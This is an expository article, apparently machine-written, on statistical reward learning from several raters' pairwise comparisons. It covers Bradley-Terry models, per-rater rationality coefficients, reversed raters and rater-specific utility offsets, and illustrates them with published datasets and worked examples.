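# Noise and taste in reward learning: per-rater rationality coefficients and per-rater utility parameters

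## How rewards are learned from several raters' comparisons

Reward learning uses people's judgements to estimate a number, the reward, that measures how good an item is. The items can be a chatbot's answers, a robot's movements or the universities in a student survey. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers of large language models collect preferences between answers, fit a reward to those preferences, and train the model to produce answers that score higher. The judgements usually come from many people who disagree, and what the reward measures depends on how the estimation method accounts for their disagreement.

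Raters usually judge by pairwise comparison, in which they see two items and pick the better one. A rater is whoever supplies the comparisons, whether a paid annotator, a survey respondent or an AI judge. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the second reply. Comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one or ranking a long list. However, comparisons have no zero point. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can give identical answers although one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

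### From utilities to choices

A utility is the number a model assigns to an item for a rater. Raters do not always pick the item with the higher utility, so the model uses the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to turn a difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 73 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and 5 gives 99.3 percent. The inverse function turns a probability p back into the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

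On the log-odds scale the standard model of comparisons is a subtraction:

log-odds(i over j) = u_i − u_j

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo described it in 1928 for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments for it. One of the simplest, due to I. J. Good, assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Multiplying odds means adding log-odds, which leads to the formula above.

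In Cattelan's data, adding log-odds along a chain of comparisons predicts some choices well and others less well. The survey asked 303 students in Vienna where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Among those with a preference, London beat Paris by 186 to 91 (log-odds 0.715) and Paris beat Milan by 121 to 59 (0.718). The sum, 1.433, predicts that 81 percent would choose London over Milan, and 80 percent did. Adding the log-odds for Paris over Milan and Milan over St. Gallen predicts that 66 percent would choose Paris over St. Gallen, but 58 percent did.

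The Bradley-Terry formula also follows from a model of noisy choice. Suppose that at each comparison a random error is added to each item's utility, and the rater picks the item with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer right tail, their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Normal errors give the older Thurstone model, whose fitted results are usually very similar.

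Work on reward learning mostly writes this as Boltzmann-rational choice, after the distribution of the same form in physics. In the version of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βu), where u is its utility and β is a rationality coefficient. With two options this becomes

log-odds(i over j) = β(u_i − u_j)

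At β = 0 the rater picks each item half the time, and as β grows, the probability of picking the better item approaches 1. For a utility difference of 1, that probability is 55 percent at β = 0.2, 73 percent at β = 1 and 99.3 percent at β = 5. The inverse of β is the temperature, which corresponds to the spread of the Gumbel errors. Jeon and colleagues also derive the rule without assuming random errors in utility. They show that it is the most random way of choosing that keeps the average reward within a fixed distance of the best. A rater who tolerates a larger shortfall has a lower β.

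*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives two explanations of the randomness that lead to the same equation. In the first, each rater has fixed biases and answers deterministically, and the percentages arise because the biases vary across the population. In the second, the utilities are fixed and each answer is partly random. Raters who are certain but want different things can therefore produce the same overall percentages as raters who want the same thing but are uncertain.

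### Why ordinary reward models pool the raters

In ordinary reward modelling, developers put everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fit one utility for each item, with β fixed at 1. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, notes that the standard objective drops the index recording who gave which answer. This is harmless if all raters share one utility and are equally reliable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, say this assumption treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists it among the implicit premises of RLHF, which supposes that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

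Developers also have practical reasons to pool raters' comparisons. They usually want one reward to train one system, and their data are thin. Sun and colleagues observe that a typical response appears in a single comparison, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. A neural network can compensate by predicting utilities from the text, so that data on one response inform its estimates for similar ones, but splitting the data by rater leaves much less for each fit. Many datasets would not permit the split. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few preference datasets have several people judge the same item and keep their separate labels. MultiPref does, with 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1 percent of the time, which is too often to attribute to chance without checking.

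A small example shows what pooling loses. Suppose that 60 percent of all answers favour item A over item B. Here are two populations that would produce this figure:

- Every rater is unsure, and picks A 60 percent of the time.
- Every rater is certain. Sixty percent of them always pick A, and 40 percent always pick B.

Now fit the pooled model. Let d be the utility gap between A and B, and p the share of answers for A. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, chooses the d that makes the observed answers most probable, which means maximising

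p ln σ(d) + (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this expression is p − σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = p. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled share, a result that Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. With p = 0.6, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in both populations. This matches the gap of every unsure rater but of no certain rater, since each certain rater has a very large gap in one direction or the other.

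Collecting more anonymous comparisons would not show whether raters are unsure or disagree with each other. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for comparisons in which the rater must choose A or B. They score an answer for A as +1 and an answer for B as −1, take each rater's long-run average, and measure persistent disagreement by the variance of these averages across raters. If every rater is unsure and chooses A 60 percent of the time, every average is 0.2 and the variance is 0. If 60 percent of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, the averages are +1 and −1 and the variance is 0.96. Populations with any variance between 0 and 0.96 can also give 60 percent of their answers to A. In one such population, one rater in five always chooses A, and the other four have no preference and flip a coin because they must answer. When two populations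 give the same share of answers to A, any test for telling them apart from anonymous answers must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

The two populations still call for different treatment. When raters are unsure, averaging more answers gives a better estimate of a preference they share, but when they are divided, it picks a winning response despite their disagreement. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a free utility for every response, the pooled fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. A compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to can therefore outrank a response that a narrow majority prefers to it. Divided tastes can also produce majorities that no single set of utilities can fit. Dong and colleagues give the case in which two thirds of answers favour the first response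 over the second, two thirds the second over the third, and two thirds the third over the first. Each comparison requires a utility gap of ln 2, or 0.693, but the three gaps must add up to zero because they form a cycle.

### A model with parameters for each rater

Keeping the rater's identity allows a richer model. For rater k comparing items i and j, write

log-odds_k(i over j) = β_k[(μ_i + δ_ki) − (μ_j + δ_kj)]

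Here μ_i is the consensus utility of item i, which the model treats as common to all raters. The utility deviation δ_ki is rater k's own utility for item i minus μ_i. The rationality coefficient β_k controls how closely rater k's answers follow their own utilities. It is normally positive, though some models allow negative values for raters who tend to pick the item they value less. Switching each kind of per-rater parameter on or off gives four cases.

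| Case | Rationality coefficients | Utility deviations | Why raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 for everyone | all zero | chance, in equal measure for all |
| Coefficient only | one per rater | all zero | chance, in greater measure for some |
| Utilities only | 1 for everyone | a set per rater | different wants, plus equal chance |
| Both | one per rater | a set per rater | different wants, plus unequal chance |

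All four kinds of model are in use. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, confirm that β is typically constant across annotators and comparisons, as in the pooled case. Liu and colleagues describe the coefficient-only model as a common way to represent differences in expertise or attention, but object that a single number per rater cannot describe someone who is reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. They also describe a utilities-only model, which computes each rater's utility for a response from background information about the rater and features of the text.

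The full model has a great many parameters. With 1,000 raters and 200 items there are 1,000 coefficients and 200,000 deviations, and a rater may have answered only a few dozen questions. Statisticians handle this with a hierarchical model, which treats each rater's parameters as draws from a population distribution and estimates that distribution along with them. The effect is shrinkage: the estimate for each rater moves from what that rater's answers alone suggest toward the population mean. In the simplest version the rater's own estimate gets the weight

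w = (variance between raters) / (variance between raters + sampling variance)

and the population mean gets 1 − w. If the variance between raters is 1 and a rater's few answers leave a sampling variance of 4, the rater's own estimate counts for 20 percent. With sixteen times as many answers the sampling variance falls to 0.25 and the weight rises to 80 percent. Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants who had scored responses from 0 to 100, fitting a slope and an offset to convert a shared reward into each person's scores. The typical error on unseen scores was 25.52 points with one conversion for everybody, 23.73 with a separate fit for each person, and 23.33 after shrinkage. These are ratings, which do have a zero point, and most of the gain came from the offsets, so the result supports shrinkage in general more than it supports per-rater slopes.

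### What the data can and cannot fix

A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine a single value for it. Identifiability differs from precision. If a rater has answered only three questions, the estimates of that rater's parameters are imprecise, but more answers will make them precise. In the 60 percent example, anonymous answers identify the pooled share but not the division of raters behind it. Two parameters are confounded if a change in one can be offset by a change in the other, leaving every predicted answer the same.

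Some cases of this are trivial, because a convention can settle them without changing anything of substance. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the differences between utilities unchanged, so modellers normalise the utilities, for example by making them sum to zero or by setting one item's utility to zero. Similarly, raising an item's consensus utility by 1 and lowering every rater's deviation for it by 1 leaves each rater's utility for it unchanged, so modellers can require the deviations for each item to average zero across raters.

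The trade-off between β_k and δ_ki matters more, because the two parameters mean different things. Suppose the consensus gap between A and B is 1, so that a rater with no deviation and a coefficient of 1 would pick A 73 percent of the time, but rater k picks A only 60 percent of the time. Rater k may share the consensus utilities but follow them less consistently, with β_k = 0.405, or may be as reliable as other raters, with β_k = 1, but have deviations that shrink the gap to 0.405. Any coefficient and gap whose product is 0.405 predict the same answers to this question, however often k answers it. A hierarchical model will still return a single estimate, but how it divides the effect between β_k and δ_ki will depend on the assumed population distribution, not on k's answers.

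Carelessness and different tastes are hardest to tell apart from a single comparison, but real raters make many, about items that differ in many ways. We need to know how well these additional comparisons can separate a rater who follows the common utility carelessly from one who consistently wants something else, and which changes in β_k can still be offset by changes in δ_ki no matter how many comparisons the rater makes.

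## The rationality coefficient of a rater

When every utility deviation is zero, raters differ only in their rationality coefficients:

log-odds_k(i over j) = β_k(μ_i − μ_j)

Researchers developed models of this kind mainly for crowdsourcing, where some workers study each item and others click at random to collect the fee. A shared utility is a reasonable assumption when the items have a true order, such as photographs of people ranked by age. It is a stronger assumption for chatbot answers, because the model cannot represent a rater whose preferences consistently differ from the shared utility.

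### Two kinds of careless rater

Carelessness need not work by shrinking the utility gap. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed Crowd-BT, in which each rater has a quality η. With probability η the rater gives the answer that an ordinary Bradley-Terry rater would give, and with probability 1 − η the rater gives the opposite answer. For a utility gap d = μ_i − μ_j,

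P_k(i over j) = η_k σ(d) + (1 − η_k) σ(−d)

A quality of 1 gives the ordinary model, 0.5 gives random answers and 0 gives reversed ones. Errors in this model are lapses, which happen as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. In the scaled model, a careless rater has a low β and answers almost at random when the two options are close, but still usually picks the better one when the difference is large.

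The table compares a Crowd-BT rater of quality 0.8 with a scaled rater whose β is 0.57. It gives each rater's chance of picking the item with the higher utility.

| Utility gap | Ordinary rater (β = 1) | Crowd-BT rater (η = 0.8) | Scaled rater (β = 0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 91% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80% | 99% |

At a gap of 1, the two careless raters are indistinguishable. At a gap of 4, the scaled rater is right 91 percent of the time and the Crowd-BT rater 79 percent, and the Crowd-BT rater never gets above 80 percent at any gap. A dataset of close pairs therefore gives little evidence of which kind of carelessness a rater has.

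*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a variant in which the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. Since a coin flip is right half the time, this is Crowd-BT with η = (1 + q)/2. A quality of η = 0.8 corresponds to guessing on 40 percent of questions. The variant cannot represent raters who are usually wrong, because it excludes qualities below 0.5.

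Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on 12,728 answers from 624 crowdworkers, who judged which of two texts was harder to read. The answers covered 491 documents with known grade levels. At the best setting for each method, Crowd-BT ordered 69.78 percent of document pairs correctly, a scaled model 68.62 percent, and plain Bradley-Terry 68.15 percent. Unlike Crowd-BT, the scaled model in this test could not represent reversed answers, so its lower score may reflect that restriction as well as the form of error it assumes.

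### How much an answer counts

The coefficient also determines how much influence a rater has on the estimated utilities. Let p = σ(β_k d) be the probability the model gives to item i, and let y be 1 if rater k picks i and 0 otherwise. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap d, which statisticians call the score, is

score = β_k(y − p)

This is the pull of one answer on the estimated gap. For a positive β_k, an answer that the model fully expected has almost no pull, and a very surprising one has a pull of nearly β_k. The average of the squared score is the Fisher information, which measures how much one answer narrows down the gap:

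information = β_k² p(1 − p)

After n answers, the sampling variance of the estimated gap is roughly 1/(nI), where I is the information per answer. For two nearly equal items, p is close to 0.5, so I is about β²/4. One answer from a rater with β = 2 therefore gives as much information as four answers from a rater with β = 1, or a hundred from a rater with β = 0.2. The model gives careless raters' answers less weight but still uses them.

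For items further apart, the factor p(1 − p) works against a high β. At a gap of 1:

| β | Chance of picking the better item | Information about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 |

When two items differ in utility by 1, a rater with β = 8 picks the worse one about once in 3,000 comparisons. The rater's answers quickly show which item is better but hardly anything about how much better, because they would look the same if the gap were 2. Each comparison gives the most information about the size of the gap when β is about 2.4 divided by the gap, at which point the rater is right about 92 percent of the time.

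Crowd-BT gives surprising answers less weight than the scaled model does. Suppose the estimated gap is 4 and a rater picks the worse item. In the scaled model with β = 0.57, this answer has a score of −0.52, which pulls the estimated gap down. In Crowd-BT with quality 0.8, the score is only −0.05, because a lapse is a much more likely explanation than a close contest. The algorithm of Aczel and colleagues makes this discount explicit by computing the probability that each answer came from judgement rather than a guess. For the equivalent rater, who guesses 40 percent of the time, that probability is 75 percent for a right answer at gap 4 and 5 percent for a wrong one. Occasional slips on easy pairs therefore have little effect on the estimates in these models, but the models are also slower to correct a gap that is too large.

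### Which rater to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that when developers can choose among raters, always asking the one with the highest β is often a mistake. The paper's learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. Before each question, it computes the average error it would have after hearing each available rater's answer, and it asks the rater (or "teacher") who gives the smallest error. A high β is best while the learner is very unsure or does not know which item is better, because the answer makes that clear. Once it is fairly clear which item is better, the learner gains more from a rater whose occasional mistakes reveal how much better it is.

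Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 raters whose coefficients ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, it learned the reward more accurately than a learner that always asked the most rational rater, one that always asked a rater with β = 1, or one that chose raters at random. The most informative β fell as the questions went on.

The size of the gap in value between items matters when a system has to trade one kind of item against another. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends AI conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, papers on benchmarks 5 and theory papers 1. One conference offers 80 percent applications and 20 percent theory, for an average of 6.6. Another offers 20 percent applications and 80 percent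 benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth 6 instead, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The three kinds of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so a perfectly rational professor who only compares them cannot show the system which conference to recommend.

Freedman and colleagues call this type of problem a hidden utility bandit. At each step the system either makes a recommendation, whose utility it receives but does not observe, or gives up some utility to ask a rater. Their planning algorithm, which decides when to ask and whom, obtained more utility than systems that stopped asking after a fixed period. However, the fixed-period systems always asked a professor with β = 0.01. For a gap of 3, one answer from this professor carries information of 0.000025, so reducing the standard error of the gap to 1 would take about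 40,000 answers. The comparison mostly shows how much utility a system loses by relying on a nearly random rater. A more informative result is that the planner did better when it could choose the rater than when it got one at random.

To choose raters in this way, the learner needs to know their coefficients. Barnett and colleagues assume it does, while Freedman and colleagues explain what is needed to estimate them. One rater's answers to a single question determine only the log-odds, which is the product of β and the utility gap. If two raters with the same utilities answer the same question, dividing one product by the other cancels the gap and leaves the ratio of their coefficients. A rater who is right 88 percent of the time therefore has twice the β of one who is right 73 percent of the time on the same pair. To find β itself, the learner must know the gap. In a case study on vaccine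 trials, Freedman and colleagues treat three kinds of Covid test as raters. They take each test's accuracy from published studies and set the utility gap themselves, which gives coefficients of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test. Doubling the gap would halve all three coefficients.

Chen and colleagues choose the rater and the pair together without knowing the raters' qualities in advance. Their rule adds the information an answer is expected to give about the items to the information it is expected to give about the rater, with an adjustable weight on the latter. On the reading data, random selection needed 7,250 answers to reach 98 percent of the best accuracy. The rule needed 1,850 with a weight of 0 and 1,400 with a weight of 5.

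### What answers from several raters can fix

Usually nobody knows the gaps beforehand, so the coefficients and the utilities have to come from the same answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prove what such answers determine. They study AI judges that compare the outputs of language models, but the mathematics is the same for human raters. They assume that every judge can meet every pair and that the items do not all have equal utility. If two sets of parameters then predict the same answers, they must be related by

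μ′_i = aμ_i + b and β′_k = β_k/a

for some constants a and b. The reason is short. Equal predictions mean equal log-odds, so β_k(μ_i − μ_j) = β′_k(μ′_i − μ′_j) for every judge and pair. For two items with different utilities, this gives

β_k/β′_k = (μ′_i − μ′_j)/(μ_i − μ_j)

The right-hand side does not depend on the judge, so every judge's coefficient must change by the same factor. Only one common scale and one common shift remain free.

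The ratios between coefficients are therefore identifiable, but their absolute size is set by convention. Xu and colleagues make the utilities and the logarithms of the coefficients each sum to zero, so that a typical judge has a β of about 1. Each coefficient is thus relative to the rest of the pool. Suppose two judges have β = 1, and a third joins who is one eighth as sensitive. The coefficients become 2, 2 and 0.25 and every utility gap halves, even though the first two judges answer as before.

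Ignoring real differences in β between raters distorts the estimated utilities. Suppose items are spaced 1 apart in utility, and two raters with coefficients of 0.5 and 4 answer equally often. Between neighbouring items, 80 percent of their combined answers favour the better one, a log-odds of 1.40. Between items two steps apart, the share is 87 percent, a log-odds of 1.86, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers would require twice 1.40, or 2.80. More answers from the same raters would not remove this mismatch.

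Xu and colleagues measured the consequences in simulations, with 500 datasets per setting. Their model's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true utilities about 95 percent of the time at every sample size. Intervals from plain Bradley-Terry missed the true utilities too often, and did so more often as the data grew, because they were shrinking around biased estimates. The simulated judges differed only in β, so the result shows the harm of ignoring such differences where they exist, but does not test whether real judges differ in other ways.

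### Fitting the model with BoRaEM

Fitting coefficients and utilities together is harder than fitting the pooled model. The coefficients multiply the utilities, so the log-likelihood can have several peaks. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with BoRaEM, an algorithm that replaces the likelihood with a series of simpler functions.

For each answer, let d be the utility of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, and let x = βd. The model gives the answer a probability of σ(x). BoRaEM introduces a hidden random number ω for each answer, from a family of distributions known as Pólya-Gamma, and uses the identity

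σ(x) = ½ e^(x/2) × average of e^(−ωx²/2)

If ω were known, the log-likelihood of the answer would be x/2 − ωx²/2 plus a constant, which is a parabola in x and easy to maximise. The algorithm starts with every β at 0.8 and then repeats these steps:

1. It replaces each ω by its expected value under the current estimates, κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x), or 1/4 when x is 0.
2. With the utilities held fixed, it sets each rater's coefficient to β = Σd / (2Σκd²), where the sums run over that rater's answers.
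3. With the coefficients held fixed, it solves a system of linear equations for the utilities.
4. After alternating steps 2 and 3 several times, it centres the utilities on zero, fixes their overall size, and rescales the coefficients to match.

Suppose a rater has compared ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and picked the better item seven times. Then Σd = 7 − 3 = 4. At β = 0.8, κ is 0.2375, so the new coefficient is 4/(2 × 10 × 0.2375) = 0.842. The next round gives the final value, 0.847, which is the log-odds of 70 percent. In practice, Shejole and colleagues add a prior centred on zero, which would lower this rater's coefficient to 0.58. This prior treats a rater with few answers as close to random, whereas a hierarchical model would pull the rater's coefficient toward the population mean.

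Shejole and colleagues analyse the algorithm by arranging the products of coefficients and utilities in a matrix with one row per rater and one column per item. If three items have utilities of 2, 0 and −2, a rater with β = 1 has the row (2, 0, −2), one with β = 0.5 has (1, 0, −1), and one with β = −1 has (−2, 0, 2). All the rows are multiples of a single row, so the matrix has rank one. Each answer is a noisy measurement of the difference between two entries in a row, and mathematicians have studied how to recover low-rank matrices from such measurements.

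Using those results, Shejole and colleagues prove that any solution the alternating updates settle on is close to the best solution for that round. The error depends on how far the matrix that would fit that round's targets exactly is from rank one. For the algorithm as a whole, they show only that the likelihood rises until it levels off, which may be below its global maximum. The theorem's conditions are also demanding. The number of comparisons must exceed a multiple of the number of raters times the number of items. On FaceAge, the larger of their two real datasets, that product is 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons. The theorem also requires that the pairs each rater compares form no closed loop, which is hard to satisfy with so many comparisons. The main argument for BoRaEM is therefore its performance.

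In FaceAge, 4,091 workers judged which of two people looked older, and the true ages are known. Passage is a version of the reading-difficulty data, with 11,763 comparisons by 624 workers. Shejole and colleagues also tested two models that Jin and colleagues proposed in 2020. The heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model has the same formula as BoRaEM but a different fitting method, and the heterogeneous Thurstone model replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. The table shows the percentage of item pairs in the correct order.

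| Method | FaceAge | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone | 79.17 | 69.30 |
| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry | 79.20 | 69.53 |
| BoRaEM | 79.21 | 69.59 |

Per-rater coefficients add only 0.2 points on FaceAge and about 1.5 on Passage. BoRaEM is barely more accurate than the older way of fitting the same formula, although on FaceAge it took 7 seconds instead of 83. The gain on FaceAge is probably small because the people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences. That screening removes raters who make mistakes even on easy pairs, the kind Crowd-BT describes best, which may be why the scaled models do slightly better than Crowd-BT on FaceAge but worse on Passage.

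The gap widened when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to FaceAge, until spammers made up 44 percent of all workers. Some answered at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some reversed the right answer. BoRaEM and the two heterogeneous models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley-Terry's accuracy fell sharply.

Extra parameters can also make the ranking worse. In simulations with no reversed raters and few answers, plain Bradley-Terry ranked the items better than the models with coefficients, because there was too little data to estimate a coefficient for each rater. When there were many answers, the models with coefficients ranked the items better.

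### Coefficients for AI judges

An AI judge can report a probability for its preference as well as a choice. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) fit these probabilities with a model called BT-σ. It divides the utility gap by a number for each judge, and the inverse of that number serves as β. Because the model fits reported probabilities, among judges that agree with the common ranking, those that report extreme probabilities get higher coefficients than those that report probabilities near 50 percent.

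Eight small open-weight language models judged news summaries in a test of BT-σ. Averaging the judges' probabilities produced rankings whose average rank correlation with human scores was 0.452. Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all the judges raised it to 0.494, and BT-σ reached 0.505. Crowd-BT, which uses only the judges' choices and not their probabilities, reached 0.484. Most of the improvement over averaging came from fitting a common ranking, and the coefficients added a little more.

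Qian and colleagues also checked what the coefficients measure. For each judge they counted cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Judges with fewer cycles had higher coefficients, with a correlation of 0.90 on the summaries and 0.93 on a set of dialogues. The coefficients correlated less strongly with the judges' agreement with humans, at 0.72 and 0.67. These figures are rough because there were only eight judges, but the difference makes sense. No single set of utilities closely fits the choices of a judge with many cycles, so its coefficient has to be low. But a judge can avoid cycles and still disagree with humans, for example by ranking the summaries by length.

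Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges consistently share such a bias, the fitted ranking will have it too. They also argue that a consistent minority can gain influence because the coefficient rewards consistency, not agreement with the majority. The formula only partly supports this, because a judge's coefficient measures how strongly its answers follow the shared utilities. A perfectly consistent judge with an unrelated ranking gets a coefficient near zero, unless its answers are decisive enough to reshape the shared ranking. Xu and colleagues are more cautious about their own coefficient, describing it as relative to the ranking the model has learned and not as a measure of correctness.

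### Negative coefficients

Some raters consistently pick the worse item, perhaps because they misread the instructions. The information in a rater's answers depends on β², so a rater with β = −1 is as informative as one with β = 1, provided the model can reverse the answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses this in TriTrust-PBRL, a method for training simulated robots from comparisons of their behaviour. Each rater has a trust coefficient, which is a β that can take either sign. The method trusts a rater's answers when the coefficient is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and flips them when it is negative.

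The data move the coefficients through the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to β, which for one rater is

Σ(y − p)d

If the rater usually picks the item with the higher estimated utility, the sum is positive and β rises. If the rater usually picks the other one, β falls below zero. If the answers are random, β moves toward zero on average.

Allowing both signs creates a new ambiguity, because reversing every utility and every coefficient at once leaves all predictions unchanged (the case a = −1 in the theorem above). But a robot trained on utilities with the wrong sign learns to do the opposite of what people wanted. Hosseini and colleagues settle the sign by starting with all utilities at zero and equal trust in every rater, so the first update is an ordinary pooled fit and the majority determines the direction.

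The method was tested in 200 simulated runs for each mix of raters. With three reliable raters and one reversed rater, it found the right direction every time. When the utilities started from large random values instead, it did so in only 36 percent of runs. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it found the wrong direction every time. In a test with ten raters, it succeeded in about 99 percent of runs whenever reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and did little better than chance when the numbers were equal. On simulated control tasks with a reliable majority, it also trained good behaviour in cases where a method that weighted all raters equally failed.

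Crowd-BT depends on a majority in the same way. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, raters had an average quality of 0.33, so most of their answers were wrong. Crowd-BT put only 11 percent of item pairs in the right order when every rater's initial quality was set to perfect. The figure rose to 90 percent when each rater's quality was first estimated from five questions with known answers.

A reversed rater has to be consistent to be useful. In further simulations by Hosseini and colleagues, a rater who followed the reversed utilities more weakly received a negative coefficient closer to zero. A rater who reversed only a quarter or a half of the answers received a coefficient near zero or slightly above it, so that rater's answers had little influence. Even a clearly negative coefficient does not show why the answers are reversed, since it could equally come from a rater who misunderstood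 the question or one who sincerely prefers the opposite.

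## The utility parameters of a rater

A negative coefficient reverses a rater's entire ranking. It cannot describe someone who agrees with the other raters about accuracy but prefers shorter answers. Utility deviations can. With a β of 1 for every rater, the model is

log-odds_k(i over j) = (μ_i − μ_j) + (δ_ki − δ_kj)

Only the difference between two deviations enters the formula, so some deviations leave no trace in comparisons.

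### An offset that cancels

Suppose rater k likes everything more than other raters do, so that δ_ki equals the same number c_k for every item. Then

(μ_i + c_k) − (μ_j + c_k) = μ_i − μ_j

and the offset disappears. A generous rater and a harsh one give the same comparisons.

The offset remains in star ratings, where it appears as leniency. Suppose a typical guest would give two hotels 4 and 3 stars, and a lenient guest would give them 5 and 4. Both guests prefer the first hotel by the same margin. But if only typical guests rate the first hotel and only lenient guests rate the second, both hotels average 4 stars. Personal offsets accounted for most of the improvement Raj found on PRISM's 0-to-100 scores, but they would have made no difference in comparisons.

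The offset can also vary from prompt to prompt. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that a reward model trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt can add the same amount to both scores without changing its prediction. In their example, the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The model gets both comparisons right, but it scores the preferred response to the second prompt far below the rejected response to the first.

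This is a problem for their method, which predicts whether a given user would like a single unlabelled response and so needs one threshold that works across prompts. It therefore adds a penalty on the squared average of each pair's scores, which pulls both pairs in the example toward 0.5 and −0.5. The penalty makes the scores easier to compare but adds no information about how much the user liked either pair. It pulls the scores of two excellent responses toward the same centre as those of two poor ones.

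### Offsets for positions and groups

An offset survives when it applies to one item of a pair and not the other. The simplest case is a preference for whatever comes first on the screen. If γ_k is the amount that rater k adds to the first item, and item i comes first, then

log-odds_k(i over j) = μ_i − μ_j + γ_k

With a position offset of γ_k = 0.5, the rater picks the first of two equally good items 62 percent of the time. If item i's utility is higher by 1, the rater picks it 82 percent of the time when it comes first and 62 percent when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.5 and 0.5. Half their sum is the utility gap, 1, and half their difference is the position offset, 0.5. If item i always came first, the rater's choices would determine only the sum of the gap and the offset, 1.5.

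Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons*, use an offset for a group of items. Let g_i be 1 if item i belongs to the group and 0 if it does not. Their method, BARP, fits

log-odds_k(i over j) = μ_i − μ_j + θ_k(g_i − g_j)

The offset θ_k matters only when the two items come from different groups. BARP alternates between updating the items' utilities and the raters' offsets.

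On IMDB-WIKI-SbS, the dataset of age comparisons that Shejole and colleagues call FaceAge, Ferrara and colleagues let θ_k be the amount that worker k adds to the perceived age of men's faces. The estimates formed a bell-shaped distribution centred near zero, so some workers tended to see men as older and others women. Workers with a large positive θ_k made more mistakes when the woman was older. Across workers, θ_k was unrelated to mistakes on same-gender pairs, which suggests that BARP was measuring something other than general carelessness.

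In simulations, 50 raters with known offsets each compared 100 pairs. BARP's ranking stayed accurate when the offsets were strong but averaged zero, while Crowd-BT misclassified some strongly biased raters as people who reverse their answers. BARP's ranking also stayed accurate when most raters leaned the same way, but the likelihood cannot explain that result, because adding 1 to the utility of every item in the group and subtracting 1 from every θ_k leaves all predicted answers unchanged. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish a bias that all raters share from a real difference between the groups, so how much of the difference BARP attributes to bias depends on its starting values and update rule.

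### Sensitivity to irrelevant features

Some raters may ignore the items altogether on part of their questions. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, describe such raters with a model called Factor-BT:

P_k(i over j) = q_k σ(μ_i − μ_j) + (1 − q_k) σ(r_k · x_ij)

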